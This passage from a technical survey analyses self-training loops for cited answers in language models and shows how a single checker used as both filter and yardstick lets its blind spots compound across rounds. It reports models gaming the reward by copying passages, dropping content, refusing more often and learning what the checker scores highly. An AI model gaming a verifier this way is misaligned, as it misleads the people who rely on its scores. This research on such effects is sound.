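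The decline on ELI5 is harder to dismiss. Claim recall fell from 11.9 to 9.6 percent, a difference of about 70 of 3,000 claims, and it also fell in both reduced versions. The base model had scored 13.4 percent with no training and only two worked examples in its prompt. Claim recall is not an independent measure, because TRUE computes it. But START's completeness score uses the same calculation to reward answers during training, so the loop selected for coverage on invented documents, yet coverage measured the same way fell on real ones.

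The run without the warm-up looks worst, because its answers became less correct as its citation scores rose. On ASQA, citation F1 climbed from 34.4 to 54.6 to 62.4, while exact match fell from 35.7 to 33.5 to 28.6. On ELI5, F1 rose from 14.4 to 42.2, while claim recall fell from 12.1 to 6.4. This run began with a pass rate of 3.24 percent, so in the first round the model trained on a small and probably unusual set of answers.

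### Falling quality without false citations

Answers can get worse in a citation loop even if no false citations spread. A model that learns to stick to its documents stops adding what it remembers, so its answers lose content when the documents are poor.

Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, saw this in CaLF, a loop that starts from four cited example answers and then samples, filters and fine-tunes in rounds. On ELI5, CaLF's citations were much better than those of the same model trained only on the four examples, but human graders rated its answers less informative (3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.13). Aly and colleagues attribute the lower score to the weak keyword search that finds passages for ELI5, because CaLF kept to the passages even when they contained little of use. START used the same search method on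 ELI5, so its falling claim recall could have the same cause.

Some of the fall could also be noise, since Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs. When Aly and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds, the standard deviation of correctness on ELI5 ranged from 0.3 to 2.1 points across models.

On ASQA, the full version of START worked from the same documents and its exact match rose, so poor documents do not explain the result of the run without the warm-up. Shorter answers could explain it, because exact match and claim recall both count how much of the reference content an answer contains. A short answer loses points even if everything in it is right. Huang and colleagues do not report answer lengths.

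The model may also have copied more from the retrieved passages, since copying raises citation scores and can lower exact match. When Aly and colleagues used the first 100 tokens of the retrieved passages as the answer, exact match was 22.8 percent, compared with 39.9 percent for CaLF.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, showed that training can push a model toward such answers. They used reinforcement learning instead of rounds of filtering, and the reward was the share of sentences that the retrieved passages support, according to a checker. The reward can be written as:

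$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Here *ρ* is the share of sentences that the model copies, *s_c* is the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and *s_a* is the share it accepts of sentences in the model's own words. Suppose the checker accepts 95 percent of copied sentences and 80 percent of the others. The reward is then 86 percent if the model copies 40 percent of its sentences and 90.5 percent if it copies 70 percent, although the sentences in its own words are no more reliable.

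Training Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, raised its reward on ASQA from 87.1 to 98.9 percent. The copied share of the text rose from 38.8 to 72.8 percent, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6 percent. DPO, the preference method in START, had a milder effect, raising the copied share to 53.4 percent, shortening answers to 56 words and lowering exact match to 41.8 percent. Even when the two answers in each training pair copied about equally, the copied share rose to 44.9 percent.

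Attempts to prevent the copying made the model overcautious. With a penalty for copying, it refused to answer 64.5 percent of the questions. With a penalty for moving too far from the original model, copying stayed at its old level, but refusals rose from 6.1 to 14.7 percent and the answers had less content.

Despite these losses, the share of unsupported sentences fell in the median setting for every reward that Pham and colleagues compared. They had a different model, Gemma-4-31B, judge the sentences that each trained model had written in its own words. They point out that a model can lower this share by leaving out risky sentences, without getting better at the ones it keeps. Their own method gives credit only to supported sentences that the model neither copies from the passages nor takes from the question. It cut the error rate by 38 percent at the median and increased the number of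 supported sentences by 46 percent.

START's falling quality scores are therefore consistent with a model that makes fewer false citations and also says less. Unlike this experiment, START rewards completeness, which should discourage very short answers, but it does so only on the synthetic questions. Poorer answers also occur outside self-training. *C²-Cite*, a 2026 study of citation training, found that Front, its method's strongest rival on citation quality, gave lower-quality answers on ELI5 than a method with worse citations.

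### One checker as filter and yardstick

If TRUE consistently accepts some kind of unsupported statement, START's evaluation also counts those statements as successes. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly warns that "selection and evaluation errors can be correlated" in a system where one entailment model both selects source passages and scores the citations.

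Aly and colleagues measured the effect by trying four checkers as CaLF's filter and always evaluating with TRUE. CaLF normally filters with AlignScore, which has a different architecture and training data from TRUE, and uses TRUE only for evaluation. The table also gives each checker's AUC, which measures how well it ranks consistent text above inconsistent text on a separate benchmark.

| Checker used as filter | AUC of the checker | CaLF's citation F1 according to TRUE |
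|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based model | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| TRUE | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| Newer T5-based model | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Except for TRUE, more accurate checkers produced better citations. On that pattern, a checker as accurate as TRUE should have produced an F1 of about 73. The other 8 or 9 points probably come from using TRUE twice, an effect Aly and colleagues attribute to "model biases leaking through evaluation". The experiment used only 32 training answers per round and one dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

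The model could have gained the extra points from TRUE without making any citation worse, by learning to avoid well-supported wording that TRUE rejects. Human grades of the model filtered by TRUE would have shown whether the extra points came from this or from false citations, but Aly and colleagues collected grades only for the normal version of CaLF.

*Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect in GenDiE, a three-round loop for keeping answers faithful to their passages. GenDiE normally scores its own sentences by how probable they are given the passages, but for one round the researchers used TRUE instead. On ASQA, the resulting model scored 2.1 points higher than the normal version according to TRUE, but only 0.8 points higher according to AlignScore. Its exact match was 1.3 points lower than the normal version's, and also lower than before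 the round. These differences are small and come from one round of training, but their direction is what one would expect if the model had partly learned to produce what TRUE scores highly.

If START's scores were inflated by as much as CaLF's, the effect on the overall result would be modest, since citation F1 on ASQA rose from 23.5 to 80.0. But it rose only 8 points from round 1 to round 3, where any compounding should appear, so this bias could explain the later gains. A second checker would have helped here. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* reports that replacing the entailment model in ALCE with GPT models produced similar trends but generally lower scores.

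### Human grades

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an entailment model such as TRUE "may not adequately detect cases of partial support", and they also had two annotators grade the citations of START and four other systems. The annotators judged 76.2 percent of START's statements fully supported, 18.3 percent partially supported and 5.5 percent unsupported. ChatGPT came closest, with 68.5, 22.1 and 9.4 percent. START also had the highest rating for comprehensiveness, 4.6 out of 5, and was just behind ChatGPT on correctness.

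The table below compares these grades with TRUE's for the four systems that have both, showing the share of statements graded as fully supported. TRUE's figure is the plain average of citation recall on the three datasets, using round 3 for START.

| System | Full support: annotators | Full support: TRUE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 76.2% | 66.2% | 10.0 |
| Model trained on Llama 3 70B's answers | 54.6% | 39.2% | 15.4 |
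| FGR (reinforcement learning on citation rewards) | 58.4% | 52.0% | 6.4 |
| Self-RAG (trained on GPT-4's answers) | 45.7% | 40.8% | 4.9 |

The best evidence that self-taught citation produces real improvement comes from comparing human grades with TRUE's. START's human score is 10 points higher than its TRUE score, a gap in the middle of the range for the systems compared. If START had mainly learned to exploit TRUE's leniency, its TRUE score should be unusually high relative to its human score. CaLF's human grades are also higher than TRUE's, with a citation F1 on ASQA of 93.7 against 81.5.

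A TRUE score below the human figure does not rule out a blind spot, because statements TRUE wrongly rejects partly offset those it wrongly accepts. Suppose people judge 76 of 100 statements fully supported, and TRUE accepts 60 of those and 6 of the other 24. Its score would be 66 percent, well below the human figure, but it would have accepted a quarter of the statements that lack full support. Comparing TRUE's verdict with the human grade for each statement would show how often it makes this error, but Huang and colleagues published only totals. They also asked the annotators to name the type of error whenever a statement lacked full support, but did not publish those counts.

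The sample is also small. The annotators graded 150 answers, 10 per dataset for each system. More importantly, they graded START at only one point in training, so their results cannot show drift across rounds. The share with partial support, 18.3 percent when graded, could have been higher or lower in round 1.

### Loops that filter and evaluate differently

CaLF and GenDiE are more informative about drift than START because their usual evaluations include checkers that did not select the training data. Two newer loops also separate the checker used in training from the one used in evaluation. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a cited answer, label its own citation errors and then correct them. *REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer from a given passage instead of from memory, without citation marks.

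| Loop | What filters | What evaluates | Scores by round? | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | TRUE | TRUE, exact match, accuracy | Yes | 30 answers, at one point in training |
| CaLF | AlignScore | TRUE, exact match | Yes | 90 answers, at one point in training |
| GenDiE | The model's own probabilities and reference answers | TRUE, AlignScore, exact match | Yes | None |
| FineRef | AlignScore, a relevance model and reference answers | TRUE, exact match | No | 400 samples of the checkers' labels |
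| REFO | HHEM-2.1-Open, a faithfulness checker | Exact match, overlap with reference answers | Yes | None |

The scores by round are mostly reassuring. CaLF's citation F1 rose for about three rounds, then leveled off. Another measure, which counts correct information only if the retrieved passages support it, also improved. The loop stops when the pass rate no longer rises, so it never runs for long after the gains have ended.

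Between the first and third rounds of GenDiE, faithfulness scores on ASQA rose from 63.0 to 69.2 on TRUE and from 70.2 to 73.9 on AlignScore, while exact match rose from 43.1 to 43.6. Neither checker had filtered the training data, so the model cannot have learned their errors directly from their verdicts. But a version of GenDiE that scored whole answers instead of single sentences became less faithful on ASQA over the rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the model could not judge long answers reliably, so it trained on badly chosen pairs. A loop with a poor filter can therefore make a model worse, and here outside checkers were enough to detect the decline.

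Unlike START, FineRef keeps a corrected answer only if both its citation F1 and its match with a reference answer exceed those of the first attempt. This rejects corrections that improve the citations by dropping correct content. The model trains on its own accepted corrections for three epochs, then with reinforcement learning. Leaving out the self-generated corrections reduced citation F1 on ASQA from 85.2 to 81.5 and exact match from 43.4 to 41.1. The corrections therefore improved both a citation score computed with TRUE, which had no part in the filtering, and exact match, which uses no checker. Peng and colleagues report these results only for the end of training.

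REFO ran the longest, with five rounds of 1,000 questions each. The model answers each question once with the passage and once without it, and DPO trains it to prefer the answer written with the passage. The model then learns to prefer its current answers to those of its previous version. In both steps, HHEM scores the two answers, and a pair stays in the training data only if the preferred answer outscores the other by a set margin.

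One of REFO's tests, NQ-Swap, replaces the correct name in a passage with a different one, so a model that answers from memory gets the question wrong. Llama 3 8B improved from 73.5 to 90.1 percent on this test, and the average over three such question sets did not collapse in five rounds. However, REFO stops its repeated comparisons within a round and discards the latest version of the model as soon as the evaluation score fails to rise, so a decline is less likely to appear. Exact match also measures only whether the model took the right name from the passage, and misses the errors that matter most for citation, such as dropping a hedge or turning a correlation into a cause.

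### Blind-spot errors by round

No published study of a citation loop appears to have measured how often the checker accepts unsupported statements in each round. Each available human check covers a single point in the loop, and some examine the checker before the model has had much chance to learn the checker's errors.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents with a reward that includes citations. People reviewed the automatic checker's verdicts on ten of the agent's search records and found it right on 95.1 percent of 164 citation criteria. The agent produced those records after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning against the checker, so the checker may be less accurate on what the agent writes later.

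For FineRef, Peng and colleagues had two people review the checkers' labels on 400 test samples. The labels were more than 90 percent accurate, both for citations that do not match their statements and for citations that are irrelevant to the question. They report only one review, and one review cannot show whether the labels became less accurate as the model trained.

The closest result to a round-by-round measurement comes from a checker that trains itself, rather than a model that cites. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) put a 7-billion-parameter checker through four rounds of improvement, three of which retrained it on examples aimed at its weaknesses. They tracked six kinds of error, including swapped names, inflated scope and fabrication. Accuracy was 42 percent for swapped names and 78 percent for fabrication, and the weaker categories received more of the new examples.

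By the fourth round, the checker's F1 had risen by 14.9 points on HaluEval, a test of invented content, and fallen by 12.4 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It barely changed on two other benchmarks, and the average over all four rose by about one point. Yuan and colleagues had expected steady improvement on every benchmark, and they attribute the result to drawing the new examples from a single type of data. A rising F1 could hide a similar trade-off in a citation loop, such as fewer citations to irrelevant passages but more overstated claims.

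## When does repeated filtering make a checker's errors grow?

Even without counts of false acceptances in each round, we can calculate when they would multiply. A type of error becomes more common when the checker accepts it at a higher rate than it accepts the model's statements overall. In the long run, such errors displace good citations only if the checker accepts them at a higher rate than it accepts citations that fully support their statements.

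### The selection rule

Suppose a model writes 1,000 cited statements, and 300 of them have only partial support. The checker accepts 745 statements, including 285 of those 300. Statements with only partial support now make up 38 percent of the set, up from 30 percent. If retraining makes the model reproduce the accepted mix exactly, 38 percent of its next batch will have only partial support, and the checker will filter that batch in the same way.

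In general:

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i\cdot\frac{a_i}{\bar a},\qquad \bar a=\sum_j s_j\,a_j$$

Here s_i is the share of statements of kind *i*, a_i is the rate at which the checker accepts that kind, and ā is the pass rate, the average acceptance rate across all statements. Because ā is the same for every kind, it cancels when we divide one kind's share by another's. After *t* rounds, the ratio of kind *i* to kind *j* has changed by a factor of (a_i/a_j)^t.

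*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves an equivalent rule for image generators that train on the pictures their users pick. In its model, a picture's chance of being picked is proportional to e^r, where r measures how much people like it. If users choose from a very large number of pictures, each round multiplies the probability of generating a picture by that picture's e^r divided by the average e^r. This is the rule above with e^r in place of the acceptance rate. If users choose from only K pictures, no picture's probability can grow more than K-fold in a round, so selection is weaker.

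### Fading, persisting and taking over

In a hypothetical example, 50 percent of a model's statements initially have full support, 30 percent have partial support and 20 percent have none. The checker accepts 90 percent of the fully supported statements and 5 percent of the unsupported ones. The outcome of repeated filtering then depends on how often the checker accepts partially supported statements.

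| Acceptance rate for partial support | Pass rate in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Share with partial support after 3 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61%, 79%, 84% | 9% | about 0% |
| 90% | 73%, 89%, 90% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 74.5%, 91%, 92% | 41% | 64% |

If the checker accepts 50 percent of partially supported statements, their share shrinks toward zero. At 90 percent, it accepts them as often as fully supported statements, so the ratio of partial to full support stays at 3 to 5, and partially supported statements settle at 37.5 percent of the total once the unsupported ones are gone. At 95 percent, partially supported statements slowly replace the fully supported ones.

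The pass rate rises in all three cases. Under the rule, it increases each round by the variance of the acceptance rates divided by their average. It therefore rises whenever the checker accepts some kinds more often than others, even if it favors the wrong ones. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for their picture scores. START's rising pass rate is thus consistent with any of the three cases.

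Even a count of all errors can mislead if it stops early. In the 95 percent case, the share of statements without full support falls from 50 to 40 percent in the first round, because the filter removes nearly all the unsupported ones. The share then rises slowly and passes 50 percent again in the tenth round. A researcher who graded the model only before training and after round 3 would find an improvement.

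In every case, partial support makes up a growing share of the remaining errors, rising from 60 percent at the start to over 99 percent after three rounds, even when partial support itself is becoming less common. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes self-improving loops as a selection process that removes the errors a checker can detect and keeps the ones it cannot.

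Human grades of START's output weakly suggest this pattern. Of its statements that lacked full support, 77 percent had partial support, compared with 51 to 71 percent for the other four systems in Huang and colleagues' human evaluation. But the sample is so small that a few statements could account for the difference between START and the next-highest system.

Repeated filtering also selects among good citations, so a checker's bias against rewording can compound even when no false citation spreads. Suppose the checker accepts 95 percent of copied sentences and 50 percent of sound reworded ones, as in the earlier example. If the two start out equally common, copied sentences make up 87 percent of the total after three rounds.

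### Can a checker prefer partial support to full support?

On average, TRUE accepts sound citations more readily than flawed ones. It accepted a larger share of supported statements than of unsupported ones on all seven *AttributionBench* datasets, though on ExpertQA the margin was only 45 to 36 percent.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, make this margin the deciding quantity in a theory of reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. They call it J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. If p is the share of wrong answers, training changes it at the rate

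$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Only J can be negative, so its sign sets the direction and everything else affects the speed. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, stay put if it is zero, and take over if it is negative. In experiments with artificial errors in the feedback, a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative.

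The theory uses one acceptance rate for all wrong answers, which hides the kinds of error that the checker usually accepts. In the example where partial support takes over, the checker at first accepts 59 percent of all statements without full support, and J is 0.31. After one round, most of the errors it can recognize are gone. It accepts 92 percent of those that remain, and J falls to −0.02. Rad and colleagues allow for acceptance rates that change during training, in which case J gives only the current direction of training. A positive J before training is therefore weak evidence that errors won't grow over many rounds.

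J can also differ between ways of writing. In ExpertQA, TRUE accepted unsupported statements in the *AttributionBench* sample more than twice as often as it accepted well-supported statements from a system that wrote from memory. The comparison is rough, but it makes it plausible that TRUE would more often accept a near-copy that drops the word "may" than an accurate paraphrase. Nobody seems to have tested that pair directly.

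### Rules that magnify a small preference

START keeps an answer only if every statement in it passes, which can turn a checker's slight preference into a strong one. Suppose the checker accepts 95 percent of overstated statements and 90 percent of sound ones, and judges each statement independently. An answer made of five overstated statements passes with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.77, while one made of five sound statements passes with probability 0.90⁵, or 0.59. In each round, an overstated answer is therefore 31 percent more likely to pass than a sound one, compared with 6 percent for a single statement. If the model starts with three overstated answers for every five sound ones, 57 percent of its answers are overstated after three rounds. Reaching that share would take 15 rounds if the filter judged single statements.

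This requires overstated sentences to cluster in the same answers. If overstated and sound sentences were mixed at random, the other four sentences in an answer would affect the chances of both kinds equally, and the advantage would stay at 6 percent. Some clustering is likely, since a model that drops hedges in one sentence will probably drop them in the next.

The same rule speeds up the removal of errors that the checker usually catches. If the checker accepts an overstated sentence half the time, five such sentences all pass only 3 percent of the time.

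Asking a checker several times and taking the majority verdict has a similar effect. It reduces the errors that the checker usually catches but lets through more of the ones it usually misses. If each verdict accepts a given error with probability 0.3, a majority of three accepts it with probability 0.22, but if each accepts it with probability 0.7, the majority's probability rises to 0.78. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves more generally that if most wrong answers fool most judges, adding votes increases false acceptances.

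### Many samples for hard questions

Generating more answers per question gives hard questions a better chance of producing one that passes. This changes which questions enter the training data. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied the effect in loops that train models on mathematics with DPO. They start from the probability that an accepted answer is wrong:

$$\Psi = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

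Here α is the probability that the model answers the question correctly, and ε is the checker's blind-spot rate. The denominator is the probability that an answer passes, assuming the checker accepts every correct answer.

The number of samples does not appear in the formula, so for any one question, an accepted answer is as likely to be wrong after 16 tries as after 2. But Ψ depends heavily on difficulty. With a blind-spot rate of 10 percent, 2 percent of accepted answers are wrong if the model gets the question right 80 percent of the time, but 83 percent are wrong if it gets the question right 2 percent of the time.

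If a loop uses equal numbers of these easy and hard questions and keeps one accepted answer for each question that has any, drawing more samples per question can raise the share of kept answers that are wrong, even with the same checker. With 2 samples per question, nearly all the easy questions but only 22 percent of the hard ones produce an accepted answer, and 17 percent of the kept answers are wrong. With 16 samples, 87 percent of the hard questions produce one, and 40 percent of the kept answers are wrong.

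Rao and colleagues tested the prediction on solutions by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Their checker compared only the final answer with an answer key, so a solution with flawed reasoning could pass. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before the checker accepted at least one solution and rejected at least one. Three people with mathematics PhDs then graded 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from.

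| Grader | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% wrong | 35% wrong | 49% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% wrong | 18.4% wrong | 24.4% wrong |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% wrong | 9.5% wrong | 12.6% wrong |

The difference between 28 and 49 percent is too large to be chance, but the difference between 28 and 35 percent could be chance. Both language models found the same trend but missed at least half of the flawed solutions that the experts' rates imply. An automatic audit can therefore show that false acceptances are rising while badly understating their number.

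The evidence that they harm training is weaker. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with 16 samples per problem, fell from 21.5 to 20.7 percent average accuracy over four rounds, while the version trained with 2 samples ended at 21.7 percent. But on two Qwen3 models, 16 samples did slightly better than 2. When Rao and colleagues fixed the training set at 5,000 pairs, the Llama model's accuracy was 21.3 or 21.4 percent at every sampling budget.

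In another test, a fifth of the answer key was replaced with zeros. Sampling turned up a solution matching a corrupted answer 4.3 percent of the time with 2 samples and 28.1 percent of the time with 16. But taking more samples also brought in more good examples, and after four rounds the 16-sample model was more accurate, at 19.1 percent against 12.7 percent for the 2-sample model.

The checker determines whether the extra samples are worth their errors. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programs it had written, keeping the same number of programs each time. When the filter kept only programs that passed all their tests, going from 8 to 32 samples per problem added 1.62 points of accuracy. When it kept programs that passed at least half their tests but not all, the same increase added 0.31 points, which was indistinguishable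 from zero. This second filter is the closest available analogue to a citation checker that accepts partial support, but it is harsher than any real one because it excludes fully correct work.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the effects of the two kinds of checker error. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with failing ones lowered performance by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for every problem had almost no effect, because the rest could fill the training set. This favors a strict checker, unless its false rejections fall disproportionately on one style of answer, as TRUE's seem to fall on reworded sentences.

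For a user who wants only one answer, a small sampling budget limits the harm from the checker's errors. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most the number of samples times the average false-acceptance rate. With 5 samples and a rate of 1 percent, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. With large budgets, the checker's precision limits how high the success rate can go. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a model of easy and hard tasks.

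In a citation loop, a hard question is one for which the model rarely writes a fully supported answer. When START was run without the warm-up, the model rarely wrote such answers at first, with a pass rate of 3.24 percent. If TRUE had accepted every good answer and 1 percent of the bad ones, about 30 percent of the answers it kept in that run's first round would have been bad, compared with 1.4 percent in the normal run, which began with a pass rate of 42.5 percent. The 1 percent is hypothetical, but the contrast may help explain why answers got worse in the run without the warm-up.

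### What the rule leaves out

The selection rule assumes that retraining reproduces what the filter kept, but models also generalize. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, training on programs that failed some of their tests raised the share of fully correct programs by 2.11 points. The rule would predict no gain, because none of the added programs were fully correct. Generalization can help or hurt in a citation loop. A model that learns not to cite irrelevant passages might also become more careful about overstatement, or a model trained on examples with a dropped hedge might learn to drop other hedges.

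Rajput and colleagues add both effects to a simple model. Let d be the share of errors that the checker detects and b the share in its blind spot. Each round changes b as follows:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b-\gamma\,(d-d_{\text{new}})+\alpha\,b$$

The γ term is spillover, in which learning to avoid detectable errors also removes some blind-spot errors. The α term (unrelated to the α above) is reinforcement from training on false acceptances. In a simulated classification task, 33.4 percent of the output was wrong when the model never trained, 24.9 percent when it trained on corrected versions of its rejected answers, and 29.6 percent when it also trained on the answers the checker accepted. Training on false acceptances therefore added errors, but fewer than spillover removed. START would probably get less spillover, because it has no teacher to supply a correct answer for every rejected one.

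The rule also keeps the acceptance rates fixed and only redistributes kinds of error that already exist. A kind with a share of zero stays at zero, a limit that Rad and colleagues also note in their theory. A real model can produce new wordings, some of which the checker may accept more easily. Its errors may also become harder to spot as it improves. With GPT-4o mini checking grade-school mathematics, Rajput and colleagues found a blind-spot rate of 12 percent for a model with half a billion parameters and 55 percent for one with 14 billion. These were separate models, not rounds of one loop, and the larger one made fewer errors to begin with. But if a model's errors became similarly more convincing over the rounds, a kind of error that had been fading could start to spread.

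Preference pairs strengthen selection because they also use the rejected answers. If the checker accepts an overstated candidate 95 percent of the time and a sound one 90 percent of the time, the probability that only the overstated one passes is 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.095, and the probability that only the sound one passes is 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.045. When exactly one passes, it is therefore the overstated one 68 percent of the time. Filtering alone favors the overstated candidate by 1.06 to 1, while the pairs favor it by 2.1 to 1. If the checker accepted overstated candidates only half the time, the pairs would favor the sound one by 9 to 1. Preference optimization produced much of START's improvement, so it could worsen or reduce blind spots by more than the filtering arithmetic suggests.

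Finally, START ranks the answers that pass by how much of the reference answer they cover, which can reward claims the documents don't support. Suppose the reference answer states that cycling lowers blood pressure and improves sleep, but the documents mention only blood pressure. A careful answer that makes only the first claim gets a completeness score of 0.5, below START's threshold of 0.8. An answer that makes both claims scores 1. If TRUE overlooks the missing evidence, START trains on the answer with the unsupported claim and discards the careful one. This should be uncommon in START, because the model writes the documents around the reference claims. It would matter more in a loop that trained on search results, which often lack evidence for part of the reference answer.

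With such a ranking, a kind of answer spreads according to how often it both passes the checker and wins. Suppose the checker accepts 85 percent of overreaching answers and 90 percent of careful ones. With the checker alone, overreaching answers should become rarer each round. But if an overreaching answer that passes is 10 percent more likely to win the ranking than a careful one that passes, its effective rate is 93.5 percent, compared with 90 percent for careful answers, and overreaching answers eventually become dominant.

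## What does research on model collapse predict for filtered loops?

The selection rule assumes that each retrained model reproduces the accepted answers exactly. Real models train on limited samples and fit them imperfectly. Research on model collapse studies how this affects them over many rounds. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs. The theory comes from simple statistical models, and the experiments involve images, stories, mathematics, code and news summaries. None of this work concerns citation, so applying it to a loop like START requires extra assumptions.

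### Loops without a filter

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

Sampling alone can eliminate rare cases. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's sentences reconciles two sources that disagree, and the next model trains on a random sample of 10,000 sentences from the first. The sample has a 37 percent chance of containing no such sentence. If each model reproduces only the kinds of sentences it saw, a lost kind never returns, and after enough rounds only one kind is left. Models that are too simple to represent the data, or that training fits badly, can add to the loss.

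Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on real encyclopedia text cut its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then wrote a synthetic copy of the training set by continuing each passage, the next model was trained on that copy, and so on. Perplexity rose again in later models, but stayed below 115. These models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers led to a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each round kept a random 10 percent of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

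Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by keeping all the earlier data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories grew when each round's generated stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the earlier data. The larger training set does not explain this, because the error still grew, though more slowly, when an equally large set of purely synthetic stories replaced the old data.

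A linear model shows why. When new data replace old data, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, each round's data are a smaller share of the whole, and the error added in round *i* shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error stays below 1.65 times the first model's. In the experiments, models that generated faces still lost details such as glasses when data accumulated, but much more slowly than when data were replaced.

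START has no human-written cited answers to keep. Its questions, documents and reference claims stay the same in every round, which gives the loop some stability, but the model itself wrote the documents and claims.

By 2025, researchers defined "collapse" so differently that they could disagree about the same graph. For *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variety, the loss of rare cases and the appearance of invented content. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) and *Epistemic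 diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also note that the field has no agreed definition.

Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophic collapse is unlikely for models trained on the web, partly because developers don't delete the real data between models. This is less reassuring for a citation loop, which trains on newly generated answers in every round and may never have had real answers to train on.

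Their point about timescales does apply to citation loops. If sampling is the only cause of change, the expected number of rounds until a single kind of output remains is proportional to the number of training examples times the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. With 5,000 examples per round, that takes thousands of rounds, and START runs three. Chance could remove some of the rarest kinds of sentence from a citation loop, but a large change within a few rounds is more likely to come from the filter.

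### A checker with a fixed belief

A filter brings in information from outside the loop, which can prevent collapse if the information is good. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens if it is biased. Their theory uses linear regression, where the model estimates an unknown list of numbers θ* from data of the form y = x·θ* + noise. The checker has its own value for these numbers, θ_c, which is in effect its belief. It accepts a generated data point (x, y) if

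$$|y - x\cdot\theta_c| \le r\,\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

The left side is the gap between the generated y and the value implied by the checker's estimate, θ_c. On the right, σ_c is an allowance for noise, and *r* is the radius of a ball around θ_c that contains every parameter value the checker allows. A smaller *r* makes the checker stricter. The checker's bias is the distance between θ_c and the true value, θ*. Yi and colleagues assume that θ* lies inside the ball, so the checker can be biased but does not rule out the truth.

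In each round, the model generates data, the checker discards what doesn't fit, and the model makes a new estimate from the rest. The error after one round has three parts. The synthetic sample adds random noise, which shrinks as the sample grows. Some of the first model's random error survives, though filtering reduces it. The checker also adds its own bias. For a single unknown number and a very large synthetic sample, the expected squared error is roughly

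$$\sigma^2\left(m_1^2+\frac{m_2^2}{n_0}\right)\quad\text{after the round, compared with}\quad\frac{\sigma^2}{n_0}\quad\text{before it}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the data and n₀ is the number of real measurements behind the first estimate. The accepted values have m₂ times the original variance, and m₂ is always below 1. The checker causes a shift of m₁, which is zero if the checker's assumption is correct.

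Suppose there are 100 real measurements with a standard deviation of 1, so the squared error starts at 0.01, and the checker accepts values within 1 of its own estimate. If that estimate is correct, one round cuts the error to less than 0.001. If it is off by 0.05, the error still falls to 0.002, but if it is off by 0.2, the error roughly doubles to 0.021. That last checker would still help a less accurate model, such as one based on only 20 real measurements, whose error would fall from 0.05 to about 0.024.

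Over many rounds, the model ends up at the checker's belief. Let D_k be the expected squared distance between the belief and the model's estimate after *k* rounds. Yi and colleagues prove that each round changes it according to

$$D_{k+1}\;\le\;\rho^2 D_k+\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2 p}{n_k}$$

The first term on the right shrinks the distance every round, because ρ is between 0 and 1. The second term is sampling noise, where *p* is the number of unknowns and n_k is the number of accepted examples per unknown in that round. If n_k keeps growing, both the noise and the distance go to zero. The formula does not include the true value, θ*.

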